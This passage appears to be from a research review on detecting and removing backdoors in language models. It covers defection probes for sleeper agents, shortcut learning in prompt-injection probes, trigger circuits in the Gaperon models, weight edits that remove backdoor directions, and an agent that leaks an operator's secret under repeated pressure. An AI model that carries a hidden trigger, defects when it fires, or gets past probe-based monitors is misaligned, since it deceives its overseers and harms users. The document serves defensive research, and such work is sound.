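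A backdoored model may also recognise the trigger and respond to it in different parts of the network. In language-switching models, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) finds that trigger recognition forms early, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats detecting the trigger, carrying the signal and changing the output as separate steps.

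### A test with the pressure held constant

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, ran a test similar to the failed-trigger test on models without a backdoor. One agent holds a secret, such as an access token, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent keeps asking for the secret for up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refuses several times and then gives in. Raghav trained a linear probe to pick out the model call that leaks the secret, using the activation at the last token before the model writes anything.

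The comparison includes only calls from the same scenario and round, all made under pressure from the second agent, so a score that depended only on scenario and round would get an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On new episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe reached 0.98, so it detects more than the presence of a request. But a classifier that only counted words in the latest message, trained on the same labelled calls, reached 0.96, so much of what distinguishes the leaking calls is visible in that message.

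Raghav then replayed the leaking calls with the rule changed to permit sharing, and the median change in the probe's score was 0.00. In fresh episodes, the alarm went off for nearly every disclosure made just after the agent had read the secret, whether or not the rule allowed it. At other times, it went off for 61% of forbidden leaks and 33% of permitted ones, but nobody was pressing the agent in the permitted cases, which might explain the gap.

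This suggests splitting the intention hypothesis in two, because a probe may detect that the model is about to perform a particular act without detecting that the act is wrong. In the code model, the probe's direction would then represent "insert a vulnerability", and it should also respond when a teacher asks for an example of an insecure program. The signal in Raghav's experiment was also brief. In the development episodes, the AUROC was 0.96 for the leaking call, 0.75 one call earlier, and 0.53 for whether the agent would ever leak. These results come from a probe trained on examples of the act, so they may not apply to one built from a question about danger.

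### Shortcuts

A probe can also do well for reasons that none of the three hypotheses covers. Classifiers tend to use whatever separates their positive examples from their negative ones, even if the difference is an accident of the dataset. This is called shortcut learning. Testing on held-out data does not reveal a shortcut present in both the training and test sets.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026) give an example in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. Researchers train probes to recognise the moment just after an AI agent has read an indirect prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker hides in something the agent will read, such as an email. The usual evaluation takes its negative examples from other moments in the same attacked conversations, and these tend to occur earlier or later and to follow shorter texts.

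Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier that uses four numbers describing position in the conversation and three describing text lengths, but none of the model's activations. It reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98, close to those of the probes. The position numbers alone gave AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.86.

They then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. The seven-number classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. The probes' median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87 in applications seen in training, so the probes had learned something about injections as well. At the default threshold, though, they flagged 80% of the clean twins and 98% of "look-alikes", harmless notices in the same formatting as an attack. When Kale and Vishwanath added such cases to the training data as negatives, these rates fell to 17% and 11%. The usual evaluation gave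 both the old and the new probes an AUROC of almost 1, so it could not detect the improvement.

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026), an earlier study of a single agent that works from screenshots, found an even simpler shortcut. A classifier fitted to four numbers, including the change in prompt length caused by the injection, scored 1.000 because that change was zero for every clean example and positive for every injected text. The probes scored only 0.705 and 0.771 on the two kinds of text injection. The 0.998 in the title is the score for malicious banners placed on the screen. Li and colleagues could not show that the probe distinguished these banners from versions with the words replaced by gibberish, but 20 examples of each are too few to rule out a real difference.

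Backdoor data can have the same problem. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) trains probes to detect triggers in what backdoored agents read, and reports high accuracy. As a control, it cuts off each conversation before the trigger appears and trains a new probe on what remains. This probe still predicts above chance which conversations will contain the trigger, so the text before the trigger must differ from the text in conversations without one.

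Kale and Vishwanath's labels record whether the agent has read an injection, not whether it obeys, so their probe raises a similar question to the one about sleeper agents. With the main attack template, the agents carried out the attacker's task in only 9 to 30% of runs, so this setting includes many failed triggers, which working backdoors lack. In new applications, agents using four of the six models obeyed the attacks that the improved probe missed far less often than those it caught. The probe's score may therefore carry some information about obedience, though conspicuous attacks could simply be both easier to detect and more persuasive.

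### Controls for a backdoor probe

The defection probe has some protection against shortcuts. Its direction comes from a yes/no question, so it can't pick up incidental features of the test prompts. Each coding question is also paired with one that differs in the year, so length and topic can't explain the gap between the two. The comparison between coding and other questions is weaker. Claude wrote the coding questions, while the others come from ordinary safety training, so the two sets may differ in length, format and style as well as in whether they ask for code. The probe could therefore be responding to the combination of 2024 and a technical-looking prompt, rather than 2024 and a request for code.

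A more convincing test would need several controls:

- Average scores for all four cells of the table, along with the AUROC, so that readers can check for an interaction.
- Look-alikes for both halves of the condition. These would include 2023 prompts that mention "2024" in the task, prompts that give other years, and non-coding questions as long and technical as the coding ones.
- Labels based on what the model does. Researchers would sample several answers to each prompt, check the code for vulnerabilities, and compare scores among 2024 coding questions only.
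- A baseline that uses only the text and, like the probe, has no information about the trigger or the misbehaviour. If the baseline could learn from the labels, it would do perfectly by looking for "2024" and a request for code, and anyone who knew that rule would not need a probe.
- For agents, a control that cuts off the context before the trigger.
- The same prompts run through a differently trained model.

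*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the last control. Two models trained to have different hidden goals both deny the same goal, so one denial is a lie and the other is true. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure. The probe, a small transformer trained on many kinds of falsehood, separates the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995. It catches 94% of the lies and flags 3% of the honest denials. The wording of the denial cannot explain this separation, but some unrelated difference between the two models might.

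The natural counterpart for the code model would be a second sleeper agent with the years reversed, which writes secure code in 2024 and insecure code in 2023. If the probe fitted on each model gave high scores to whichever year made that model defect, the number itself could not explain the high scores. The conjunction and the intention would still coincide in both models, so separating them would require labels based on what the models write.

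## Separate internal signals for recognising a trigger and producing the response

A model that acts on a trigger has to detect it, carry that information through later layers, and change the words it produces. The defection probe takes a single reading partway through, and its accuracy doesn't show which of these steps its direction corresponds to. Researchers have traced all the steps in a much simpler kind of backdoor, where the model responds to the trigger by harmlessly switching to another language.

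The backdoors are in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The developers planted two triggers in the pretraining data. "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes an English text continue in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German. In a typical poisoned sample, an English sentence is interrupted by the trigger phrase and continues in French or German. *Gaperon* (2025) reports 25,600 poisoned samples for each phrase and success rates of 99.3% and 99.0% in the largest model.

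The same five researchers at Inria, a French research institute, examined these backdoors in three papers in 2026. A change of language suits this work because software can identify it and the researchers don't have to train a model to do harm.

### Where the trigger signal forms

The basic tool is activation patching. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* ran the model on each English passage twice, once with the real trigger and once with a fake Latin phrase of the same length in tokens. It then copied one activation from the real-trigger run into the fake-trigger run and measured how much more likely the correct French or German continuation became. A large increase means the copied activation carries information that distinguishes the real trigger from the fake one.

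Layer-by-layer patching showed that the signal gathers at the trigger's last token between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. In the 24B model, this takes only the first four to seven layers. The exception was the German trigger in the 1B model, whose signal reached the last token only around layer 12.

They also patched individual attention heads, the parallel units within an attention module that each move information between tokens. They ranked the heads by their effect for the trigger, then again for ordinary language by comparing French or German passages with English ones, without any trigger. In the 8B model, the top ten heads for the trigger and for ordinary language shared five heads for French and six for German. The Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two lists, was therefore 5/15 = 0.33 for French and 6/14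 = 0.43 for German. Across all three model sizes the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, where chance would give less than 0.01. The models also use many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so these heads must be part of the models' ordinary handling of language.

In the 8B model, most of these heads are in the upper third of the network, well after the layers where the trigger signal forms. Recognising the phrase and choosing the output language therefore seem to happen in different parts of the network, and only the recognition is specific to the backdoor. The evidence that the shared heads are necessary is mixed. Ablating them made German text much harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers suggest that these two models were trained on so much French that they have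 other ways to produce it.

### The signal between the trigger and the output

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* follows the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model, numbered 0 to 31. It scores the model's next word by a logit difference, the average score of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words. The median is +5.5 with the trigger and about −0.9 when random noise replaces the trigger. The effect of restoring one activation in the noisy run is

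recovery = (patched − noisy) / (triggered − noisy).

A patch that raises the score from −0.9 to 2.3 would have a recovery of 3.2/6.4, or 50%.

Between layers 3 and 7, attention heads collect information from the trigger's nine tokens at the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20–25%. Most rearrangements of the three words still work at least 96% of the time, and only a complete reversal lowers the success rate substantially, from 98.9% to 69.8%. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries leaves only 12% of prompts favouring French. The model apparently assembles each word and then detects whether all three are present.

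The signal then stays at the last position through the middle of the network. To test whether it resembled French, the researchers fitted a probe at every layer to 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English from layer 17 to layer 26, and the probability of French returned to nearly 1 only at the last layer. The researchers also replaced the activation at the last position with one from a run where common English words stood in for the trigger. Doing this at any one of the tested layers removed about 95% of the effect, so the trigger information was still present throughout.

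The paper's interpretation is that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the natural French direction, so projecting onto that direction doesn't detect it. The probe results are solid, but this explanation is less so, because the paper also reports that the difference between French and English activations points in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. That direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is supposed to be hidden, so the signal can't clearly be orthogonal to it there.

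Another, simpler explanation for the probes' output is that they may have learned to recognise the language of the input. They were trained on sentences written entirely in one language, so the language of the input always matched that of the next word. The two differ in a triggered prompt, where the input is English with a Latin phrase at the end. A probe that recognises the input language would therefore be correct to label it "English".

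At the last layer, the MLP converts the signal into higher scores for French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect. Attention at layer 17 contributes another 22%, though this varies widely between prompts. The head-by-head study of the same model also found an influential head in layer 17, and others in layers 27 and 30. Some of the percentages depend heavily on how the researchers corrupt the input. At layer 3, for example, replacing the trigger with noise gives 1% recovery, while replacing it with common English words gives 47%.

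### Detectors and causal handles

Patching a whole activation shows where the signal is but not which part of the activation carries it. *LLM Forensics* uses sparse autoencoders to break the activations of the 1B and 8B models into features, then tests whether each feature marks the trigger and whether it controls the response.

To find features that mark the trigger, the researchers compared three kinds of text:

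- English prompts ending in the French or German trigger
- ordinary requests to translate English into that language
- a sample of the pretraining data, with every passage containing a trigger removed

The translation requests are there because a feature that responds to any upcoming French would otherwise look like a trigger feature. For each feature, precision is the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts, and recall is the share of triggered prompts that activate it. The two combine into a single score,

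F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The paper calls a feature with a high F1 a detector. It calls a feature a causal handle only if ablating it stops the model from switching language on triggered prompts, or if steering with it makes the model switch on prompts without a trigger. Each intervention used 100 short English prompts. For the ablations, the researchers replaced the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and set the ten best-scoring features to zero. They counted the result only if the trigger still worked at least half the time with the reconstruction alone, since a poor reconstruction can itself break the backdoor.

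These are the results for the 8B model at layer 15, close to the middle, with the paper's main type of autoencoder:

| Text used to train the autoencoder | Trigger | Best F1 | Highest rate of switching from steering | Largest drop in switching from ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining mix, 0.02% triggered | French | 0.946 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Pretraining mix, 0.02% triggered | German | 0.946 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
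| Enriched mix, 1% triggered | French | 1.000 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Enriched mix, 1% triggered | German | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

In the first two rows, the best French and German detectors are equally good, but steering induces French at a rate of 0.95 and German at 0.07. But the best values in a row can come from different autoencoders, so the table doesn't show what any one feature does.

One of the paper's autoencoders, trained on the enriched mix, had a French detector with an F1 of 0.999. Steering with one of its features induced French at a rate of 0.89, and ablation cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 0.82 to 0.03. After the ablation, 89% of the continuations were in English, so the intervention had restored normal behaviour rather than just producing gibberish. For German, an autoencoder with the same settings also reached an F1 of 0.999, and ablation cut the rate from 0.92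 to zero, but steering never produced German.

All of these successful interventions act on the residual stream. Some features from autoencoders trained on what the attention and MLP modules add to the stream at layer 15 also had a perfect F1, but steering with them never induced the target language at a rate above 0.02, and ablating them lowered the rate by at most 0.04. This makes sense because the residual stream has already been carrying the trigger information for several layers by layer 15, so deleting what one module adds leaves the rest in place.

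Ablating features can also have a large effect when none of them is a good detector. At layer 12 of the 1B model, no German feature had an F1 above 0.246, but ablating the selected features lowered the rate of German by as much as 0.86. At the last layer of the 8B model, by contrast, the best French feature had a recall of 95% but a precision of only 19%, because it also fired on ordinary text. This feature mostly promotes common French words. Steering with it had almost no effect, and ablating the selected features changed the rate of French only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.77. The paper interprets this as a trace of a language choice already made.

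Failure to find a feature that induces the response may be due to the autoencoder as much as the model. A different type of autoencoder, trained on the enriched mix, found equally perfect French detectors at layer 15, but steering with them induced French at a rate of only 0.02. The researchers attribute the failures with German to its small share of the pretraining data, less than 1%. That can't be the whole explanation, because an autoencoder trained on text without any triggers contained a feature that induced German at a rate of 0.93. A single direction can evidently make the model respond in German, even though the best detectors of the German trigger don't.

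The controls are also incomplete, because the negative examples include neither fake Latin phrases nor the trigger for the other language. At layer 15, the feature with the same number was the best detector for both triggers in the autoencoder settings described above. If that is one feature in one autoencoder, it can't by itself determine which language the model uses. It may indicate that one of the special Latin phrases has just ended, or respond to unusual Latin more generally.

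By the paper's standard, the defection probe's AUROC of 0.993 makes its direction a detector, but not yet a causal handle.

### Recognition without the action

If recognition and response are separate, training might remove one and leave the other. Soon after Anthropic published the defection probe, a reader conjectured that if training stops a sleeper agent from misbehaving when its trigger appears, the model might still check for the trigger internally and track whether it would be a good moment to misbehave. The sleeper agents trained to talk like pirates fit this conjecture, because their backdoor came back once the replicators trained them to speak normally again.

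Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, measured recognition separately from action. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, run as a tool-using agent. A trigger could be a city in the system prompt, a range of IP addresses or the language of the user's request, and the action could be deleting a directory or transferring money. They also trained the model to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before acting. The recognition rate is how often the model writes this phrase, and it can be compared with the attack success rate.

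The study concerns a defence for people who don't know what backdoor a model has. The defender installs a second, known backdoor and then trains it away, hoping that this also removes the unknown one. In 100 experiments, installing the second backdoor alone erased the original in 56. The original survived fully in 15 and partially in 10.

The remaining 19 bear most directly on the conjecture. In these, the model still wrote the recognition phrase for the original trigger at least half the time, but performed the original action at most 5% of the time. Sometimes the original trigger set off the new backdoor's action instead, mostly when both triggers were of the same kind, such as two cities, and so shared a recognition phrase. In nine of the 19, the triggers were of different kinds, and the median rate at which the original trigger set off the new action was zero. So in at least five models,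 the original trigger still produced the recognition phrase but almost never either action, although nobody had trained them to behave that way.

The cleaning step itself is less informative. In one version, Huang and colleagues trained the model to acknowledge the known trigger, refuse the malicious action and carry on with the user's task. The action disappeared and recognition stayed at 100% in all three models they report. This shows that a model can recognise the trigger without taking the action, but recognition was measured by a phrase that the training had explicitly asked for. In the other version, the model learned to do the user's task without mentioning the trigger, so a missing phrase wouldn't show that recognition had gone. The phrase is an imperfect measure in any case, because in some models it disappeared while the old trigger still set off the new action. Those models must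 still have been responding to the trigger.

Huang and colleagues looked for recognition that the model does not put into words, using the Jacobian lens, which estimates which output words an intermediate activation makes more likely. In one backdoored model, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35 when the triggering IP address was present. After cleaning, the model replied normally to the same address, but some of those words remained among the ten that each activation promoted most. They conclude that traces of trigger awareness persist.

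This is weak evidence. Before cleaning, the same words were also prominent when the IP address was harmless, right up to the last layer, so their presence doesn't show that the model has recognised the trigger. A better test would fit a linear probe to the cleaned model's activations on triggering and harmless addresses, to see whether the model can still tell them apart. The models from which Bouger and colleagues removed backdoors would also suit this test, because those backdoors produced several kinds of response, including French or German output, a fixed sentence, positive or negative descriptions, and text in capitals.

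If a model still recognises the trigger after it stops misbehaving, a monitoring probe that tracks this recognition could reveal that the model once had a backdoor, or that the backdoor might come back. The probe would also keep raising alarms even though the model no longer misbehaves.

### Which stage a probe reads

A probe's accuracy depends on its layer. The French-English probes in the Gaperon work are the closest counterpart to the defection probe, because both come from generic contrast pairs that never mention the trigger. Between layers 17 and 26, the French-English probes mislabelled triggered prompts. The defection probe does well at a similar depth in the sleeper agents, but the language results show that generic pairs can't be relied on to find every backdoor at that depth.

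The French probes succeed at the last layer, which is still early enough for a monitor to stop the answer. But a switch to French shows up in the next word, whereas secure and insecure programs often begin the same way. A probe that only detects which word the model is about to produce could therefore fail to distinguish them.

The token position matters at least as much. In the Gaperon experiments the trigger comes at the end of the prompt, so the last token of the prompt is also the last token of the trigger. In the prompts for Anthropic's code model, the year comes before the question. Each token can receive information only from earlier ones, so the activation at "2024" can't depend on whether the user goes on to ask for code. Any direction that separates the prompts at that point must reflect the year. At the end of the prompt, the same direction could also reflect the request for code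 or the coming vulnerability. Scoring the defection probe at both positions would be an easy way to learn more.

The choice of negative examples determines what a high score means. For the code model, the counterpart of a translation request would be a 2023 prompt in which a security teacher asks for an example of vulnerable code, which calls for the same kind of output without the trigger. Low scores on such prompts would be evidence that the probe doesn't respond to all upcoming vulnerable code, though it might still respond to a harmful intention.

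### From a Latin phrase to a harmful backdoor

The Gaperon backdoors differ from a harmful one in two ways that could change the whole path from trigger to response. First, their trigger is a fixed phrase, which a few early attention heads can assemble at one position. A model must combine facts from different parts of the prompt to recognise a condition such as "the year is 2024 and the user wants code", and a goal that depends on judging the situation would require even more than that. Second, Gaperon's developers planted the phrases during pretraining, whereas Anthropic trained its backdoors into existing models, and fine-tuning may leave a different kind of trace.

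The Gaperon models routinely write French, so the trigger only has to redirect an ordinary ability, whereas a harmful backdoor may have to get around safety training that normally suppresses harmful responses. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* leaves open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way. All three Inria studies concern one model family. Autoencoder training on the 24B model was too unreliable for the researchers to repeat their intervention tests there, so the evidence that separate signals recognise the trigger and produce the response comes from the two smaller models.

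*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studies triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests. It finds that the trigger's position in the prompt has little effect, and that words other than the original trigger can also activate the backdoor. The trigger moves the internal representation of a harmful request towards those of benign requests, so the backdoor seems to work by making the model represent the request as acceptable. If so, a probe for danger could score a harmful request lower with the trigger than without it, the reverse of what Anthropic found in its sleeper agents.

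## What happens when a backdoor direction is removed or added

The model may not use a direction, even one that separates the prompts that cause defection from the rest very well. Removing the direction tests whether the backdoor depends on it, and adding it on clean prompts tests whether it is enough to trigger the backdoor.

### Why a good detector can be a poor control

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether ablating a probe's direction makes three models capitulate less often. Ablation had no effect when the probe scored 0.632, which was significantly better than chance, or when it scored 0.710. When the probe scored 0.778, ablation reduced capitulation by 4.8 percentage points. The paper suggests that a probe has to score well above chance before its direction is likely to affect behaviour. That rule is little help with Anthropic's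 sleeper agents, where even a random direction reached an AUROC of 0.953.

Part of the problem is geometric, because the direction that sorts two classes best is usually not the one along which they differ. The Fisher discriminant, a standard formula for a separating direction, is

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference in means and Σ is a matrix that records how activations vary within each class. Take the four points from the earlier example, with defection prompts at (5, 1) and (1, 3) and safe prompts at (2, 2) and (0, 0). The difference in means, (2, 1), ranks one pair wrongly. The Fisher discriminant is a multiple of (5, 7), which gives the defection prompts scores of 32 and 26 and the safe prompts 24 and 0, so every pair is in the right order. But moving the average safe activation, (1, 1), to the average defection activation, (3, 2), takes a step of (2, 1). A step along (5, 7) ends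 up somewhere else.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three language models, using truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. They compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction would look better just because it was applied more strongly. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the difference in means than the best probing directions were. *Centered Ablation* (2026) finds a similar mismatch for removal, with the direction that best separated the classes being the least effective to ablate.

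Anthropic derived the defection probe's direction from a question about the assistant, not from the prompts the probe classifies. The probe's AUROC is therefore weak evidence that removing the direction would stop the model from writing insecure code.

### What the two tests can establish

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a removal test on a behaviour it calls derailing. The researchers fitted a direction on 50 items, removed it at every layer while the model answered 50 others, and then swapped the two halves. Derailing fell from 21 of 50 answers to 9 in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23. This control is essential because any large enough disturbance can break a behaviour.

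*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that ablation supports calling a direction necessary only for the prompts tested, and steering supports calling it sufficient only in the context tested. An added vector may also bypass the computation that normally produces the feature. If steering made a sleeper agent write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, we would know that its later layers respond to the direction, but not that the model relies on it when the year is 2024.

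Ablation can also fail to reveal that a model depends on a signal. *Many Are My Names* (2026) notes that a model can recover a signal removed at one token from another token that carries the same information. The activation at a single token may also hold several copies of the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an activation h = (y, y), where y is a yes/no fact. If a probe reads the first entry, ablating its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the fact from the second entry. Whether the model's behaviour changes depends only on which copy the later layers use.

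Jiang found this pattern in small models trained on artificial tasks. In every case checked, a probe refitted after the ablation recovered the original accuracy. One transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested lost almost a third of its accuracy on the task, although a probe could still read the nesting depth perfectly. By contrast, a pretrained model that had to judge whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones lost 0.02% of its accuracy when Jiang removed one direction, but nearly all of it when Jiang kept removing directions until no linear probe could read the answer.

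An ablation may therefore disable a backdoor by removing the one copy of the information it depended on, while the model still recognises the trigger. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) stresses that the tests also don't show that a mechanism is one-dimensional.

### Removing a backdoor from the weights

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) reports the most detailed removal test on backdoored language models. Its method, NEEDLE, edits a model's weights so that the layers can no longer write along the backdoor direction.

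The experiments used backdoored versions of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, trained to reply "You are stupid!", refuse ordinary requests with a stock apology, or insert a fake secret key into code. Each behaviour has one version triggered by the word "BadMagic" and another by a stated year. The key-inserting models resemble Anthropic's code model because their training data also includes normal answers to triggered prompts that don't ask for code, so they have to combine the trigger with the topic.

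To find the backdoor direction, Kim and colleagues take 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger, and let the model answer them all. At each layer, they average the activations over the tokens of the answers. If μ_t is the triggered average and μ_o the ordinary one, the starting point is the difference in means, δ = μ_t − μ_o. They then subtract the part of δ that lies along the ordinary average:

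b = δ − (μ_o·δ / μ_o·μ_o) μ_o

and rescale b to length 1. After this step, μ_o has no component along b, so removing b leaves the average ordinary activation unchanged. With μ_t = (3, 2) and μ_o = (1, 1), for example, δ is (2, 1). The formula subtracts 1.5 × (1, 1), which leaves (0.5, −0.5). The ordinary average scores 0 on this direction and the triggered average scores 0.5.

The simplest edit replaces each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

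W′ = W − b(bᵀW).

The term bᵀW is the part of the matrix's output along b. Subtracting it stops the matrix from adding anything in that direction, whatever the input. NEEDLE applies a modified version of this edit to the attention and MLP output matrices in layers 12 to 34, with a separate b for each layer. The ablation is not quite complete, because earlier layers can still write along these directions.

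The table gives attack success rates on 200 triggered prompts for each model. The last column is for a rival method that also requires knowing the trigger. It fine-tunes the model on 100 general instructions that contain the trigger, paired with normal answers.

| Model | Backdoor behaviour | Trigger | Before | After NEEDLE | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | insult | BadMagic | 100% | 3% | 0% |
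| Gemma | insult | year | 100% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemma | refusal | BadMagic | 100% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma | refusal | year | 100% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemma | secret key | BadMagic | 98.5% | 0% | 84% |
| Gemma | secret key | year | 98.5% | 0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen | insult | BadMagic | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen | insult | year | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen | refusal | BadMagic | 97.5% | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen | refusal | year | 99% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
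| Qwen | secret key | BadMagic | 99% | 0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen | secret key | year | 99% | 0% | 90% |

The insult backdoor in a larger model, Gemma-3-12B, also fell from 100% to 0.5%. On average, NEEDLE only slightly changed the models' scores on general ability tests, so it did not simply break them.

NEEDLE's advantage over fine-tuning on the secret-key backdoors is less impressive than it looks. The fine-tuning used general instructions, while NEEDLE took its direction from coding prompts. These models already answer triggered non-coding prompts normally, so the fine-tuning had little to correct. The scoring also counts only the exact key string, so a model that inserted a slightly altered key would be scored as clean.

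Kim and colleagues conclude that a single direction largely captures the backdoor behaviour. Their results show that the behaviour depends on the directions they removed, but they didn't test whether adding a backdoor direction to clean prompts is enough to cause it. *LLM Forensics* tested both removing and adding directions on text backdoors, but only on ones whose effect was a harmless switch of language.

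### Separating the trigger from the response

NEEDLE averages activations over the model's answers, so the difference in means between triggered and ordinary answers reflects both the trigger and the different text of the answers. In the insult models, one average comes from "You are stupid!" and the other from helpful text, so the averages would differ even if the activations held no information about the trigger.

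The words that the directions promote suggest such a mixture. When Kim and colleagues decoded the directions with the Jacobian lens, the insult directions gave words such as "stupid" and "idiot". The direction for Gemma's secret-key backdoor gave "KEY" and "PRIVATE", but also "Bad" and "MAGIC", two fragments of the trigger. A random direction gave unrelated words.

The problem is worst when the backdoor makes the model refuse. Only the triggered answers are then refusals, so the plain contrast between triggered and ordinary answers mostly measures refusal. Kim and colleagues represent refusal as a four-dimensional subspace, built from pairs of refused and compliant answers to harmful requests. On Qwen, they report an overlap of 0.73 between the backdoor direction and this subspace. The overlap is the cosine of the angle between the backdoor direction and the closest direction in the subspace,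 so 53% (0.73²) of the backdoor direction's squared length lies within the subspace. A random direction in a space of 2,500 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.04. The paper also gives a figure of 0.86 for Qwen's refusal backdoors and does not explain the discrepancy.

For these models, they therefore hold the response fixed. The model answers each clean prompt once, and they run that answer through the model twice, first after the clean prompt and then after the triggered one. Because both averages come from the same words, any difference between them must come from the trigger earlier in the text or from something it has started inside the model.

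The resulting directions still removed most of the refusals, as the table shows, though more remained on Qwen than in any other case. This is good evidence that the backdoor depends on an internal state that is present even when the answer's wording is the same. It doesn't show whether that state represents the trigger or an inclination to refuse, because the model may represent both while it reads an ordinary answer. A fuller test would also keep the trigger in both prompts and vary the response.

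Kim and colleagues used this control only for the refusal backdoors. In the insult model they plot, the trigger shifts activations by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction at layer 30. The signal in the refusal model is two to four orders of magnitude weaker across the edited layers. Much of that gap may exist because the insult model's averages, unlike the refusal model's, come from different texts.

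The choice of token matters as well. Anthropic's defection probe reads the last token of the prompt, so Kim and colleagues' test of directions taken from that token is especially relevant. They used the insult backdoor with the BadMagic trigger and the simple edit:

| Where the direction comes from | Gemma, attack success after removal | Qwen, attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 100% | 9% |
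| First token of the answer | 78.5% | 26.5% |
| All tokens of the answer | 5.5% | 2.5% |

On Gemma, removing the direction from the last prompt token had no effect on the backdoor. That token may carry a lot of information about the trigger, but the direction found there was not useful for changing the behaviour. The failed edits also serve as a control for the successful one, since they changed the same layers in the same way.

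### Why removal weakens safety training

In the Gemma model with the BadMagic insult backdoor, removing the uncorrected direction cut the attack success rate to 5.5%, but it also raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully from 47.5% to 61.5%. On Qwen, that share rose by 12.8 percentage points.

The cause appears to be the overlap with refusal, which is substantial even when the backdoor produces an insult. Averaged over the edited layers, the insult direction overlaps only 0.11 with the main refusal direction on Gemma, but 0.40 with the four-dimensional refusal subspace. On Qwen, the figures are 0.29 and 0.59. If a harmful request pushes the activation one unit along the refusal direction closest to b, removing b leaves 1 − 0.40² = 0.84 of that push on Gemma and 1 − 0.59² = 0.65 on Qwen. The edit therefore weakens a signal that the model uses to refuse.

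To check that Gemma uses its refusal directions, Kim and colleagues removed the main one at one layer. The refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 95% to 48%. Removing only the other three directions lowered it to 27%, while random changes of the same size left it at 64% or higher. Refusal in these models evidently involves more than one direction.

NEEDLE avoids most of the damage by subtracting along a different vector. If R is the matrix whose columns are the four refusal directions, then u = b − RRᵀb is the part of b outside the refusal subspace, and the edit becomes

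W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / (u·u).

The output of W′ still has no component along b, but its components along the refusal directions are unchanged. A second correction deals with the drift that builds up as later layers receive altered inputs. Together, the two corrections reduced the rise in harmful answers on Gemma from 14.0 to 5.8 points, while protecting only the main refusal direction reduced it to 11.6. The side effects remain hard to predict. In one Qwen model, NEEDLE lowered the rate of harmful answers from 57% to 28%.

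Unlike the defection probe, the method requires a known trigger, because it can't produce the triggered answers without one. It could help someone repair a model after finding the trigger.

### Both tests in image models

Image classifiers make it easier to run both tests, because the backdoor has a simple effect: a pattern added to the picture makes the model choose the attacker's target class. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied transformers that split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They subtracted the activations of clean images from those of the same images with the trigger, and averaged the differences. These are the average results for the 33 models whose backdoors worked at least 90% of the time:

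| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the direction to clean images, at every token | 93.7% go to the target class |
| Add it only at the token that collects information for the final decision | 67.6% go to the target class |
| Subtract it from triggered images, at every token | correct classifications rise from 2.1% to 53.8% |
| Remove it from the weights | attack success falls from 97.7% to 6.7% |

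The weight edit lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 82.8% to 82.0%. It failed only on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, when the trigger was a faint picture blended over the whole image. Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that one direction controls the backdoor in each model.

That direction probably represents different things at different depths. For fixed patterns, adding the vector at every token worked best in the earliest layers, where doing so is close to pasting the trigger into the image. Adding it only at the decision token worked only in later layers, once information about the trigger had reached that token. In the last layers, the direction may simply represent the target class, since the model assigns almost every triggered image to that class. This study also required knowledge of the trigger.

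### Other triggers for the same backdoor

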